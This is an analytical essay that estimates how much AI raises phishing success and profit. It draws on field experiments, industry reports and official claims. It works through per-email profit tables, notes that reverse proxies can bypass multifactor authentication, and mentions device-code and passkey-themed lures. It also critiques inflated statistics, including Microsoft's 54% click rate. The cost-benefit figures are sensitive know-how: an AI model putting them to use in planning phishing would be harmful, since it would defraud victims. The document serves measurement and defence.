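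Real generic phishing would do worse than this template, because the 11.5% click rate came from volunteers and filters can easily block 10,000 identical messages. But the template would still cover its costs if these problems cut its revenue by 97%.

The expert's email was a template too. If one email went to 10,000 people, it would need a click rate of about 35% to match the AI tool's profit. Heiding and colleagues doubt that a single message could appeal to so many different people, and that doubt is a better argument for AI than the labor costs in their model.

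### A conversion rate from online shopping

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a phishing click leads to money, so they borrowed conversion rates from online marketing. The 2.35% is the median across industries, their low estimate of 0.6% is the rate for real estate, and their high estimate of 7.9% is the rate for food and drink. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, because people who fall for the email may be easier to deceive again, or lower, because they may notice the fraud before typing anything.

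The best real-world figure probably comes from Oest and colleagues, who found that at least 7.42% of visitors to live phishing pages later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This is close to the high estimate, but it covers only one company's customers, and the thieves may not have kept the money.

The $136 payoff is just as uncertain. Heiding and colleagues suggest it could range from $10 for a low-value password to more than $10,000 for targeted corporate fraud. They also assume that how easily someone clicks is unrelated to how much the attacker can take from them. The model excludes espionage and sabotage because their value isn't mainly financial.

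The model also leaves out any work after the click, and Heiding and colleagues say this probably makes phishing look too profitable. With their middle estimates, a click is worth 2.35% × $136, or about $3.20, which pays for five and a half minutes of follow-up at the US wage. An attacker who has to correspond with everyone who responds would soon use up that time. In Herley's model, this follow-up is the cost of pursuing unpromising victims.

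### The same sum with field results

The experiment at TU Braunschweig gives more realistic click rates. Among employees with public information online, 10.4% clicked on automated spear phishing and 6.8% on a generic email written by a language model. Czybik and colleagues estimate that each personalized email cost about three cents to generate.

For every 1,000 delivered emails, personalization therefore brings 36 more clicks. Those clicks are worth about $115 at $3.20 each and cost $30 to generate, a gain of $85. The next table applies the same calculation to the other emails in the experiment. It adds one cent per email for sending and ignores the few minutes needed to write a template.

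| Per 1,000 delivered emails | Clicks | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 49 | $157 | $10 | $147 |
| Generic, written by a model | 68 | $217 | $10 | $207 |
| Automated spear phishing | 104 | $332 | $40 | $292 |
| Manual spear phishing, global wage | 242 | $773 | $273 | $500 |
| Manual spear phishing, US wage | 242 | $773 | $4,041 | −$3,268 |

Automated spear phishing earns 1.4 times as much as the model's generic email and twice as much as the human-written one. These modest advantages are uncertain because the difference of 36 clicks was just short of statistical significance. The extra revenue could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about $235.

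The value of the extra clicks also depends on the conversion rate.

| Conversion rate | Value of 36 extra clicks | After $30 for generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (low marketing estimate) | $29 | −$1 |
| 2.35% (median marketing estimate) | $115 | $85 |
| 7.42% (visitors to live phishing pages) | $363 | $333 |

An attacker with plenty of addresses could also get about 36 more clicks by sending the generic email to another 530 similar people. That would be cheaper, costing roughly $5.

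The manual emails took seven minutes each, so 1,000 of them would take 117 hours. At the US wage they would lose a lot of money, but if the writer's time cost less than about $4 an hour, they would be more profitable per 1,000 than the tool's emails. Few people with a senior researcher's skills work for that little. Still, this result fits what the romance-baiting insiders said about trafficked workers costing less than AI.

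### From clicks to passwords

These sums assume that a click is worth the same whichever email produced it. If people who click on the tool's emails are only two-thirds as likely to lose money as those who click on the generic one, the tool's revenue advantage disappears. The Braunschweig experiment measured only clicks, so it can't rule this out.

Other tests also recorded whether people entered data after clicking. Fake Microsoft login pages at a financial company captured credentials from 75% of people who clicked on an account warning, but from 47% of those who clicked on a survey written by GPT-3.5. That difference would cancel the tool's lead in clicks, although only 12 people clicked on the warning. In the Texas experiment, the share of clickers who entered data ranged from about 19% for GPT-4's job offer to 52% for its message from a supervisor. In both tests, the story seems to have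 affected whether people entered data as well as whether they clicked.

Companies that run phishing training have much larger datasets. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025) gives a click rate of 5.42% and a password submission rate of 1.99%, so about 37% of clicks led to a password. The data cover 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). If 37% of clicks yield a password and 2.35% yield money, about one stolen password in 16 leads to money.

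*A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* is a similar analysis by the training company Pistachio, which sent 2.47 million simulated attacks to 1,288 organizations over a year. The findings cover only the 648 organizations with a complete 12-month record, which had 123,692 users. On their first simulation, 1.57% of these users gave up their credentials.

Pistachio's results also show that clicks and credential leaks don't always change in proportion. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that clicks fell by 27% between the six-month and 12-month stages of the training, while credential leaks fell by 41%. Leaks per click therefore fell by about 19%, so counting only clicks would have underestimated the improvement.

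That trend warrants caution because the two stages covered overlapping but different groups of people and organizations, and users at the six-month stage received more tests. But the share of hard tests stayed at about half, so easier emails probably don't explain the fall.

### What multifactor authentication changes

If an account has multifactor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, a thief who has only the password can't log in, so fewer stolen passwords should lead to compromised accounts. Czybik and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication for all critical services because some people will always click.

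An extra login step works the same way however well the phishing email was written. If it blocks 90% of the thefts that would otherwise have succeeded, the 36 extra clicks in Braunschweig would be worth about $12 at the middle conversion rate, less than the $30 it costs to personalize the emails. At that rate, personalization stops paying for itself once the login step blocks about 74% of thefts. At the rate from live phishing pages, the threshold is about 92%.

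Attackers can get around some forms of multi-factor authentication with a reverse proxy, a server that sits between the victim and the real login page. It passes along the password and the code, then keeps the digital token that proves the victim has logged in. The training company KnowBe4 found that the use of reverse proxies to steal Microsoft 365 credentials rose 139% over six months, according to Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven*.

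Passkeys resist this better because the user's device stores a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine website. But a new login system also gives attackers a new pretext. Microsoft has described passkey-themed attacks that compromised cloud accounts and let the attackers take data (The Hacker News, *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data*, 2026).

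The same article describes a campaign of a million emails that attempted CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as an executive to get an employee to send money. The employee is already authorized to make payments, so the criminal doesn't need to log in. Having a second person check payments would help more than requiring a login code.

### How much phishing does AI write?

Estimates of AI's share of phishing differ widely. According to Expert Insights, the training company Hoxhunt found that AI's share was below 5% for most of 2025, then reached 56% of reported attacks in December before declining slightly. KnowBe4 reported that 86% of phishing attacks were "AI driven" over a six-month period that included early 2026.

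The two companies may be counting different things. An attack could be "AI driven" because a model wrote the email, translated it, built the fake website or chose the targets. They also see different attacks. Hoxhunt's data come from messages that got past filters and that its customers' employees then reported (Baker and Cartier, *2026 Phishing Trends Report*, 2026). If AI helps emails get past filters, this sample will contain too many AI-written ones. If AI makes employees less likely to report the emails, the sample will contain too few.

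Nobody can tell from an email alone who wrote it, so estimates of authorship have to rely on clues such as writing style. Even small error rates matter when AI-written emails are rare. The program that distinguished students' text messages from GPT-4's was right about 89% of the time. If a detector were that accurate on both human-written and AI-written email, and 5% of phishing came from AI, it would label about 15% as AI-written, and most of those labels would be wrong.

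Detectors may also become less accurate as models improve. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how likely various emails were to be AI-written, it recognized text from the older GPT-3.5 more easily than text from newer models. A detector that looks for patterns in older models' text could miss much of the text from current ones.

Hoxhunt's measure of how common AI-written phishing is rose from under 5% to 56%. Ordinary detection errors can't easily explain so large a jump, unless Hoxhunt's method also changed. A few large criminal groups or a popular phishing kit may have switched to AI at about the same time. The figure doesn't show whether AI-written phishing fools more people.

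### Complaints, breaches and losses

Official crime figures have a similar problem. Heiding and colleagues cite the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received about 115,000 phishing complaints in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023. That is an increase of about 160%, though they report it as over 200%. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain any growth before then. The number of complaints also depends on how many victims know about the center and report to it. Victims usually don't know who or what wrote the message.

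The Anti-Phishing Working Group's counts also depend on reporting. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) used reports from member companies, research partners and the public, and found that scams increased across phone, email and social media. Microsoft counts the attacks that its own systems detect. According to KnowBe4's *月20億件のフィッシング* ("Two billion phishing attacks a month"), there were more than two billion a month in the same quarter, and most were attempts to steal credentials. Better detection would raise Microsoft's count even if criminals sent no more email.

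Investigations of break-ins get closer to actual harm. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that phishing was the most common way into organizations in the first quarter of 2026, accounting for over a third of the cases in which investigators could work out how the attackers got in (reported by VUB, a university in Brussels, 2026). But phishing's share can rise because other methods have become less common, and the data include only cases where someone called in the investigators.

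Verizon's 2026 breach report gives a median click rate of about 2% in phishing simulations that used phones and 1.4% in those that used email, according to Keepnet, a training company. Hoxhunt found a larger gap when it compared devices, with failure rates of 19% on mobile phones and about 6% on desktop computers. If attackers move from email to text messages, or employees read more of their email on phones, clicks could increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

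KnowBe4 recorded 49% more phishing through calendar invitations and 41% more attacks through Microsoft Teams over the same six months in which it found that most phishing was AI-driven. An increase in losses during that period could come from AI-written text, the new channels, reverse proxies or all three.

Comparing different kinds of attack within one year doesn't solve the problem either. Czybik and colleagues cite the security company Barracuda's figure that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of breaches. Taken literally, this would make a spear phishing email nearly 2,000 times as likely as a generic one to be linked to a breach. In Czybik and colleagues' own experiment, even the emails tailored by hand got only about five times as many clicks as the human-written generic email, and the automated ones got about twice as many. Much of the difference is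 probably because skilled attackers choose valuable targets and keep trying until they get in.

To isolate the effect of AI text, someone would need to compare otherwise similar attacks, knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each message and what happened after it arrived. An email provider and a bank could partly do this by following one criminal group before and after it started using AI, if its targets, fake websites and methods of moving money stayed the same. Even then, the group might have changed something else at the same time. Annual totals of complaints, breaches and losses don't allow even this limited comparison.

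## Claims of AI uplift compared with the evidence

In October 2025, Microsoft's annual report on cyber threats included the 54% click rate from the 101-person study. Governments and international bodies have made broader claims about AI and phishing, usually without naming a baseline.

### Microsoft's 54%

In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI-automated phishing emails achieved "54% click-through rates compared to 12% for standard ...". Microsoft also wrote that it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day, so a reader could easily assume the two rates come from real attacks on its customers.

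Microsoft's two click rates almost certainly come from two groups of 26 volunteers in a study by Heiding and colleagues. Both rates match the study's, and its 2024 version is the only source cited in the paragraph where Microsoft reports them. However, the citation follows a later sentence about profit, and its note mentions only profit. For many of its other statistics, Microsoft named the product or team that supplied the data, such as Microsoft Defender for Cloud, but it named none for these rates.

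Microsoft didn't mention that the "standard attempts" were copies of one edited spam email, or that a template written by people did as well as the AI.

Microsoft has since used the figure to support different claims. The 2025 report gives it as evidence that attacks have grown in "scale and efficiency", and a summary by Microsoft puts it under the heading "Speed", but a click rate doesn't measure scale, efficiency or speed. By April 2026, Microsoft was presenting the figure as an observation of real crime. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) states that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers use AI, and credits "improved precision". Microsoft could have found the same two rates in its own data, but the article cites only the 2025 report.

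The article also calls the change a 450% increase. Going from 12% to 54% multiplies clicks by 4.5, which is an increase of 350%.

An employer who took the figure literally would expect 540 of every 1,000 staff to click on an AI-written email. At TU Braunschweig, automated spear phishing fooled about 100 in every 1,000. Microsoft (2026) is more careful in the main takeaways of the next annual report. It describes phishing as still effective even as AI changes its "speed, scale, and personalization", and gives no click rate there.

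### A 32% rise in attacks on accounts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates AI as "very likely to have contributed" to a recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, because the work is well within AI's abilities and several sources describe attackers using it. These are good reasons to think AI played some part, but they don't show how large that part was, since the rating would be correct even if AI had added only one phishing email in every thousand.

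Part of the evidence for the rise is a sentence that also appears word for word in Microsoft's 2025 report: "In the first half of 2025, identity-based attacks rose by 32%." These attacks try to take over people's accounts, and Microsoft suggested that the rise might reflect more convincing AI-written lures. But Microsoft reported on the previous page that over 97% of identity attacks were password spraying or brute force, in which attackers guess passwords and don't need anyone to read an email.

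If attacks rose from 100 to 132 and 97% of the 132 were password guessing, only about four were anything else, including phishing. Those four couldn't account for a rise of 32, even if there had been none before. The 97% covers only April to June, and Microsoft may have counted attacks differently for the two figures, but the 32% increase is still poor evidence that phishing rose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists, under confirmed uses of AI, Microsoft's remark that the rise "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI", though Microsoft offered this only as a possible explanation. Another source quoted in the report describes attackers adopting AI for social engineering throughout 2024, and is better evidence of use.

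AI probably contributed little to phishing in early 2025, since AI-generated phishing made up only 1% to 4% of attacks until late that year, according to SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*.

In its section on cyberattacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it "remains uncertain" whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. It says better detection could explain some of the rise in recorded attacks. The section includes phishing only for comparison.

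### Forecasts by the NCSC

In January 2024, NCSC forecast a large uplift for novices, but "from low base". The low base matters because a novice whose emails fool one person in 1,000 could double that rate and still rarely succeed.

The forecast covered the two years to January 2026. It used terms such as "uplift" and "significant uplift" without quantifying them, so it is hard to check whether the forecast came true.

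In May 2025, NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusions "more effective and efficient". It listed social engineering among several things attackers already use AI for, and expected the most significant development to be in finding and exploiting software flaws. It again predicted uplift for novices from a low base, but this time for information gathering and disruption, so the prediction doesn't directly support a claim about phishing. The assessment draws partly on classified intelligence, which may be good evidence, but outsiders can't evaluate it.

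The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly expects social engineering to become "faster, more scalable, and more effective", in a note on a statement by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Greater speed and scale would lower attackers' costs and let them send more messages, even if each message worked no better.

### What AI developers know

AI developers publish reports on misuse of their models. They have information nobody else has because they can read attackers' requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on such reports for evidence that government-linked groups use AI in their operations.

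AI developers usually can't tell how many people received a phishing email, clicked on it or lost money, or what the attacker would have done without the model. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. That was a hacking case, but a similar figure for phishing would measure the labor saved, not whether the emails worked better.

Developers also miss some misuse. A careful criminal can run a downloaded model privately, as Czybik and colleagues assumed, and a request for a phishing email can look like a request for marketing copy.

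A developer could measure uplift directly by recruiting people with different levels of skill and randomly giving half of them access to its model. Everyone would write phishing emails for the same targets, with the usual templates and search engines available, and the developer would send the emails as simulated phishing. The uplift at each skill level would be the difference in clicks and working time between people with the model and people without it.

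| Claim | Attacker | Baseline | Evidence | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 54% against 12% | Not specified | One edited spam email | Clicks by 52 volunteers | Success per message |
| NCSC, "significant uplift" (2024) | Novices | What they could do without AI | Expert judgment | General ability at social engineering |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "very likely" contributed | Criminals and states | None | Reports of AI use and rising attacks | Number of attacks |
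| Developers' misuse reports | Users of their own models | None | Records of what attackers asked for | Use of AI |

### Uplift by type of attacker

An attacker can gain from AI by sending more messages or by succeeding more often with each one. If nothing else changes, the overall uplift is

uplift = (messages with AI ÷ messages without) × (success rate with AI ÷ success rate without)

For a novice who already sends badly written emails to a million addresses, AI hardly changes the number of messages, because sending them was already nearly free. Any uplift has to come from a higher success rate, and its size depends on how many people the errors had put off.

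AI can save time for a skilled writer who researches every target, even if its emails get a lower click rate. In the Braunschweig study, the tool's click rate was 43% of the human expert's, but it produced about 9.4 emails in the time the expert needed for one. It therefore got about 4 times as many clicks per hour, and the expert would have been free to do something else.

| Attacker | Likely method without AI | Main gain from AI |
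|---|---|---|
| Novice who writes poorly in the target's language | Generic email with errors | More clicks per message |
| Novice who rents a phishing service | Ready-made template | Little, unless the service adds tailoring |
| Skilled writer who sends one template to everyone | Good template | Hours of writing time |
| Skilled writer who researches each target | Tailored email | Many more targets |

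Many novices probably belong in the second row. Microsoft describes a subscription service, Tycoon2FA, that sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month and at its peak accounted for about 62% of the phishing that Microsoft blocked. It operated in a market where one supplier handled templates, another distributed the emails and another turned stolen access into money. Subscribers didn't need to write well in any language. But a supplier that improves its templates with AI passes the improvement on to every customer, including those who would never have used a language model.

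### Languages that attackers once wrote badly

Fluency could matter most in languages that few foreign criminals can write. Japanese is a plausible example, because its business emails follow politeness conventions that are hard for an outsider to imitate. Fluent phishing emails might get more clicks from Japanese readers. Criminals who had never targeted Japan might also start to do so, and only this second effect is language reach.

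There is good evidence that criminals use AI to translate. Workers in the romance-baiting compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they did so routinely. The evidence of what they gain from it is weaker. Microsoft includes "language translation" in a chart of ways that AI can help attackers, but doesn't quantify the benefit. Microsoft's 2026 article mentions adapting content to local audiences in the same paragraph as the 54% figure, which came from an experiment that didn't test translation.

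Country totals don't help much either. Microsoft reports that Japan accounted for 2.6% of the customers affected by cyber threats in the first half of 2025, the same share as Canada, but that figure covers every kind of threat and only one period.

A better measure would compare growth in two languages. Suppose that phishing in Japanese rose from 10 to 40 emails per 1,000 mailboxes after language models became available, while phishing in English rose from 100 to 150. Japanese phishing would have grown by a factor of 4 and English phishing by a factor of 1.5, so something would have raised the Japanese figure by a further factor of about 2.7. Translation would be a natural explanation, but a change in Japanese banking or a new local phishing kit could have the same effect. To find out whether each email also worked better, researchers would have to test old and new Japanese phishing emails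 on native readers.

### The case for a large uplift

People who expect a large uplift can point out that tailoring, once the expensive part of spear phishing, now costs a few cents per email. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents and suggested that attackers were using AI to personalize them. Huntress also tracked device-code phishing, in which a criminal starts a login and persuades the victim to approve it by entering a short code on a login page. It recorded a 1,380% increase in these attacks in early 2026, compared with the second half of 2025, and linked much of the increase to subscription services with AI-powered workflows.

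The published experiments may also understate what AI can do now, because they tested models much weaker than current ones. In Braunschweig, even small models fooled some staff who knew an exercise was coming. A current model might come closer to the human expert's click rate.

The best reply is that none of this shows a large gain over a good template. Simple software can vary the names and phrases in every email without personalizing them, and attackers have a reason to do so because filters look for repeated text. Device-code phishing was also spreading quickly before 2026. Microsoft found that 93% of the cases it observed in the year to June 2025 came in the last six months. The method gives criminals access without a password and often evades detection tools, so they had good reasons to adopt it whether or not AI wrote the emails.

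Newer models should write better generic emails too. If a stronger model raised the click rate for tailored emails from 10% to 20% and for generic ones from 7% to 14%, attackers would get twice as many clicks, but tailored emails would still get about 1.4 times as many as generic ones. The warning in Braunschweig may have reduced clicks on both kinds of email equally.

### The case for a modest uplift

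Sceptics can point out that AI-written emails were still a small share of detected phishing almost three years after ChatGPT came out. If AI had multiplied profits, criminals should have switched sooner. Many had access to competent templates, and GPT-4 did no better than a professional when both wrote about the same scenario, except in one email about an eclipse.

The disruption of the phishing service Tycoon2FA suggests that criminals depend on more than good writing. In early 2026, Microsoft seized 330 of the service's domains with help from Europol and other partners, and it later reported that this had contributed to sustained declines in several major phishing techniques during the second quarter. Language models were as available as before, so the criminals must have lacked something else, probably servers and working ways around multifactor authentication.

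By Hoxhunt's measure, criminals did switch to AI at the end of 2025. They may have been slow to adopt something useful, or AI may merely have saved them time. But saving time can do a lot of harm when it lets a spear phisher write to thousands of people instead of dozens. Even a 1.5-fold uplift in clicks would matter if it applied to a large share of the world's phishing.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker than the one from the Tycoon2FA takedown, since criminals may copy each other's habits for years without working out what pays best. But the takedown is also limited evidence, because Microsoft saw attackers move to its chat program, Teams, which may explain some of the decline in phishing emails.

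The evidence that AI saves attackers a lot of labor is better than the evidence that it greatly increases clicks. People who claim large uplift and people who doubt it are often talking about different attackers. A spear phisher with a long list of varied targets could gain a lot from AI even if a criminal who rents a good template gains almost nothing.

### Persuasion in long conversations

Some research finds that AI can be very persuasive in conversation, but it would be a mistake to expect it to have a similar advantage over people in phishing emails. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI chat partner got more than twice as many people to install an app as human partners did.

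In a conversation, a chatbot can find out what someone doubts and respond. If Dana Ortiz, the fictional lab manager, says she has never heard of a supplier, it can offer an explanation. The sender of an email gets one attempt to convince her, and she may read only the subject line. Volunteers in conversation studies have also agreed to keep talking, whereas most people who distrust an email delete it.

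Phishing emails often don't work by persuasion. Staff at UC San Diego Health probably clicked on the vacation policy email because it looked like something human resources would send. A more persuasive version might have drawn fewer clicks by making a routine notice look unusual.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that understanding of how AI manipulation works is limited, and calls for more research under realistic conditions. It is unclear how well the results apply to real conversations, let alone to email.

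Claims of AI uplift are more relevant when an email or text only starts a conversation. Microsoft reports that most device-code phishers first contact victims through messaging apps, sometimes posing as someone the victim trusts. In another type of attack, criminals sign someone up to hundreds or thousands of newsletters, then call or message as IT support and offer to fix the flooded inbox. The newsletters are genuine, so the outcome depends on the criminal's skill in the conversation that follows. Better conversation would raise the share of victims who hand over access or money, but email experiments usually measure earlier steps.

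### A test that isolates fluency

To measure the effect of fluency, an experimenter would keep the story, sender, subject line, personal details, layout and link the same, and randomly vary only the quality of the language. For Ortiz, the versions might look like this.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Dana, your solvent delivery is delayed until Thursday. Please confirm the new date here." |
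| Light errors | "Dana, your solvent delivery is delayed untill Thursday. Please confirm the new date here." |
| Heavy errors | "Dana, you solvent delivery are delay until Thursday. Please to confirm new date here." |

The errors should come from real phishing emails, so that the experiment tests mistakes criminals actually make. Before any emails go out, independent readers should check that all three versions make the same request with the same urgency, because a clumsy sentence might also seem ruder or more alarming.

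The experiment would need more than one story, because a typo may make readers more suspicious of an email that claims to be from a bank than of one that claims to be from a colleague. The experimenter could write 20 stories, produce all three versions of each and send every participant one email chosen at random. Comparing versions within each story would prevent an unusually good story from distorting the result.

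Recipients shouldn't know when the test is coming, and all the emails should go out at about the same time, since colleagues warn each other. The experimenter should count deliveries, clicks, attempts to enter a password and reports to the security team. The main test would bypass spam filters. A separate run through ordinary filters would show whether errors also affect delivery.

If 10% of people click on a correctly written phishing email and 8% click on a version with heavy errors, the errors have put off 20% of potential clickers. About 3,200 people per version would be enough to detect that difference. Testing whether errors matter more in an email posing as a bank than in one posing as a colleague would take more people. If correcting the errors raised clicks by two percentage points more for the bank email than for the colleague email, the experiment would need about 25,700 people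 in total, split equally among correct and flawed versions of both.

A result of "no difference" would be useful only if it were precise. With click rates near 10%, narrowing the margin of error on the difference to half a percentage point would take about 27,700 people per version. That is too many for most employers but not for a large training company such as Pistachio.

A fourth version of the email would connect the result to claims about AI. The experimenter would give a language model the email with heavy errors and let it change anything, including the story. Suppose 8% of recipients clicked on the original, 10% on the corrected version and 14% on the model's rewrite. The model would have added six percentage points, two of them from fluency. The other four would have come from changes that a person with a better idea for a story could also have made.
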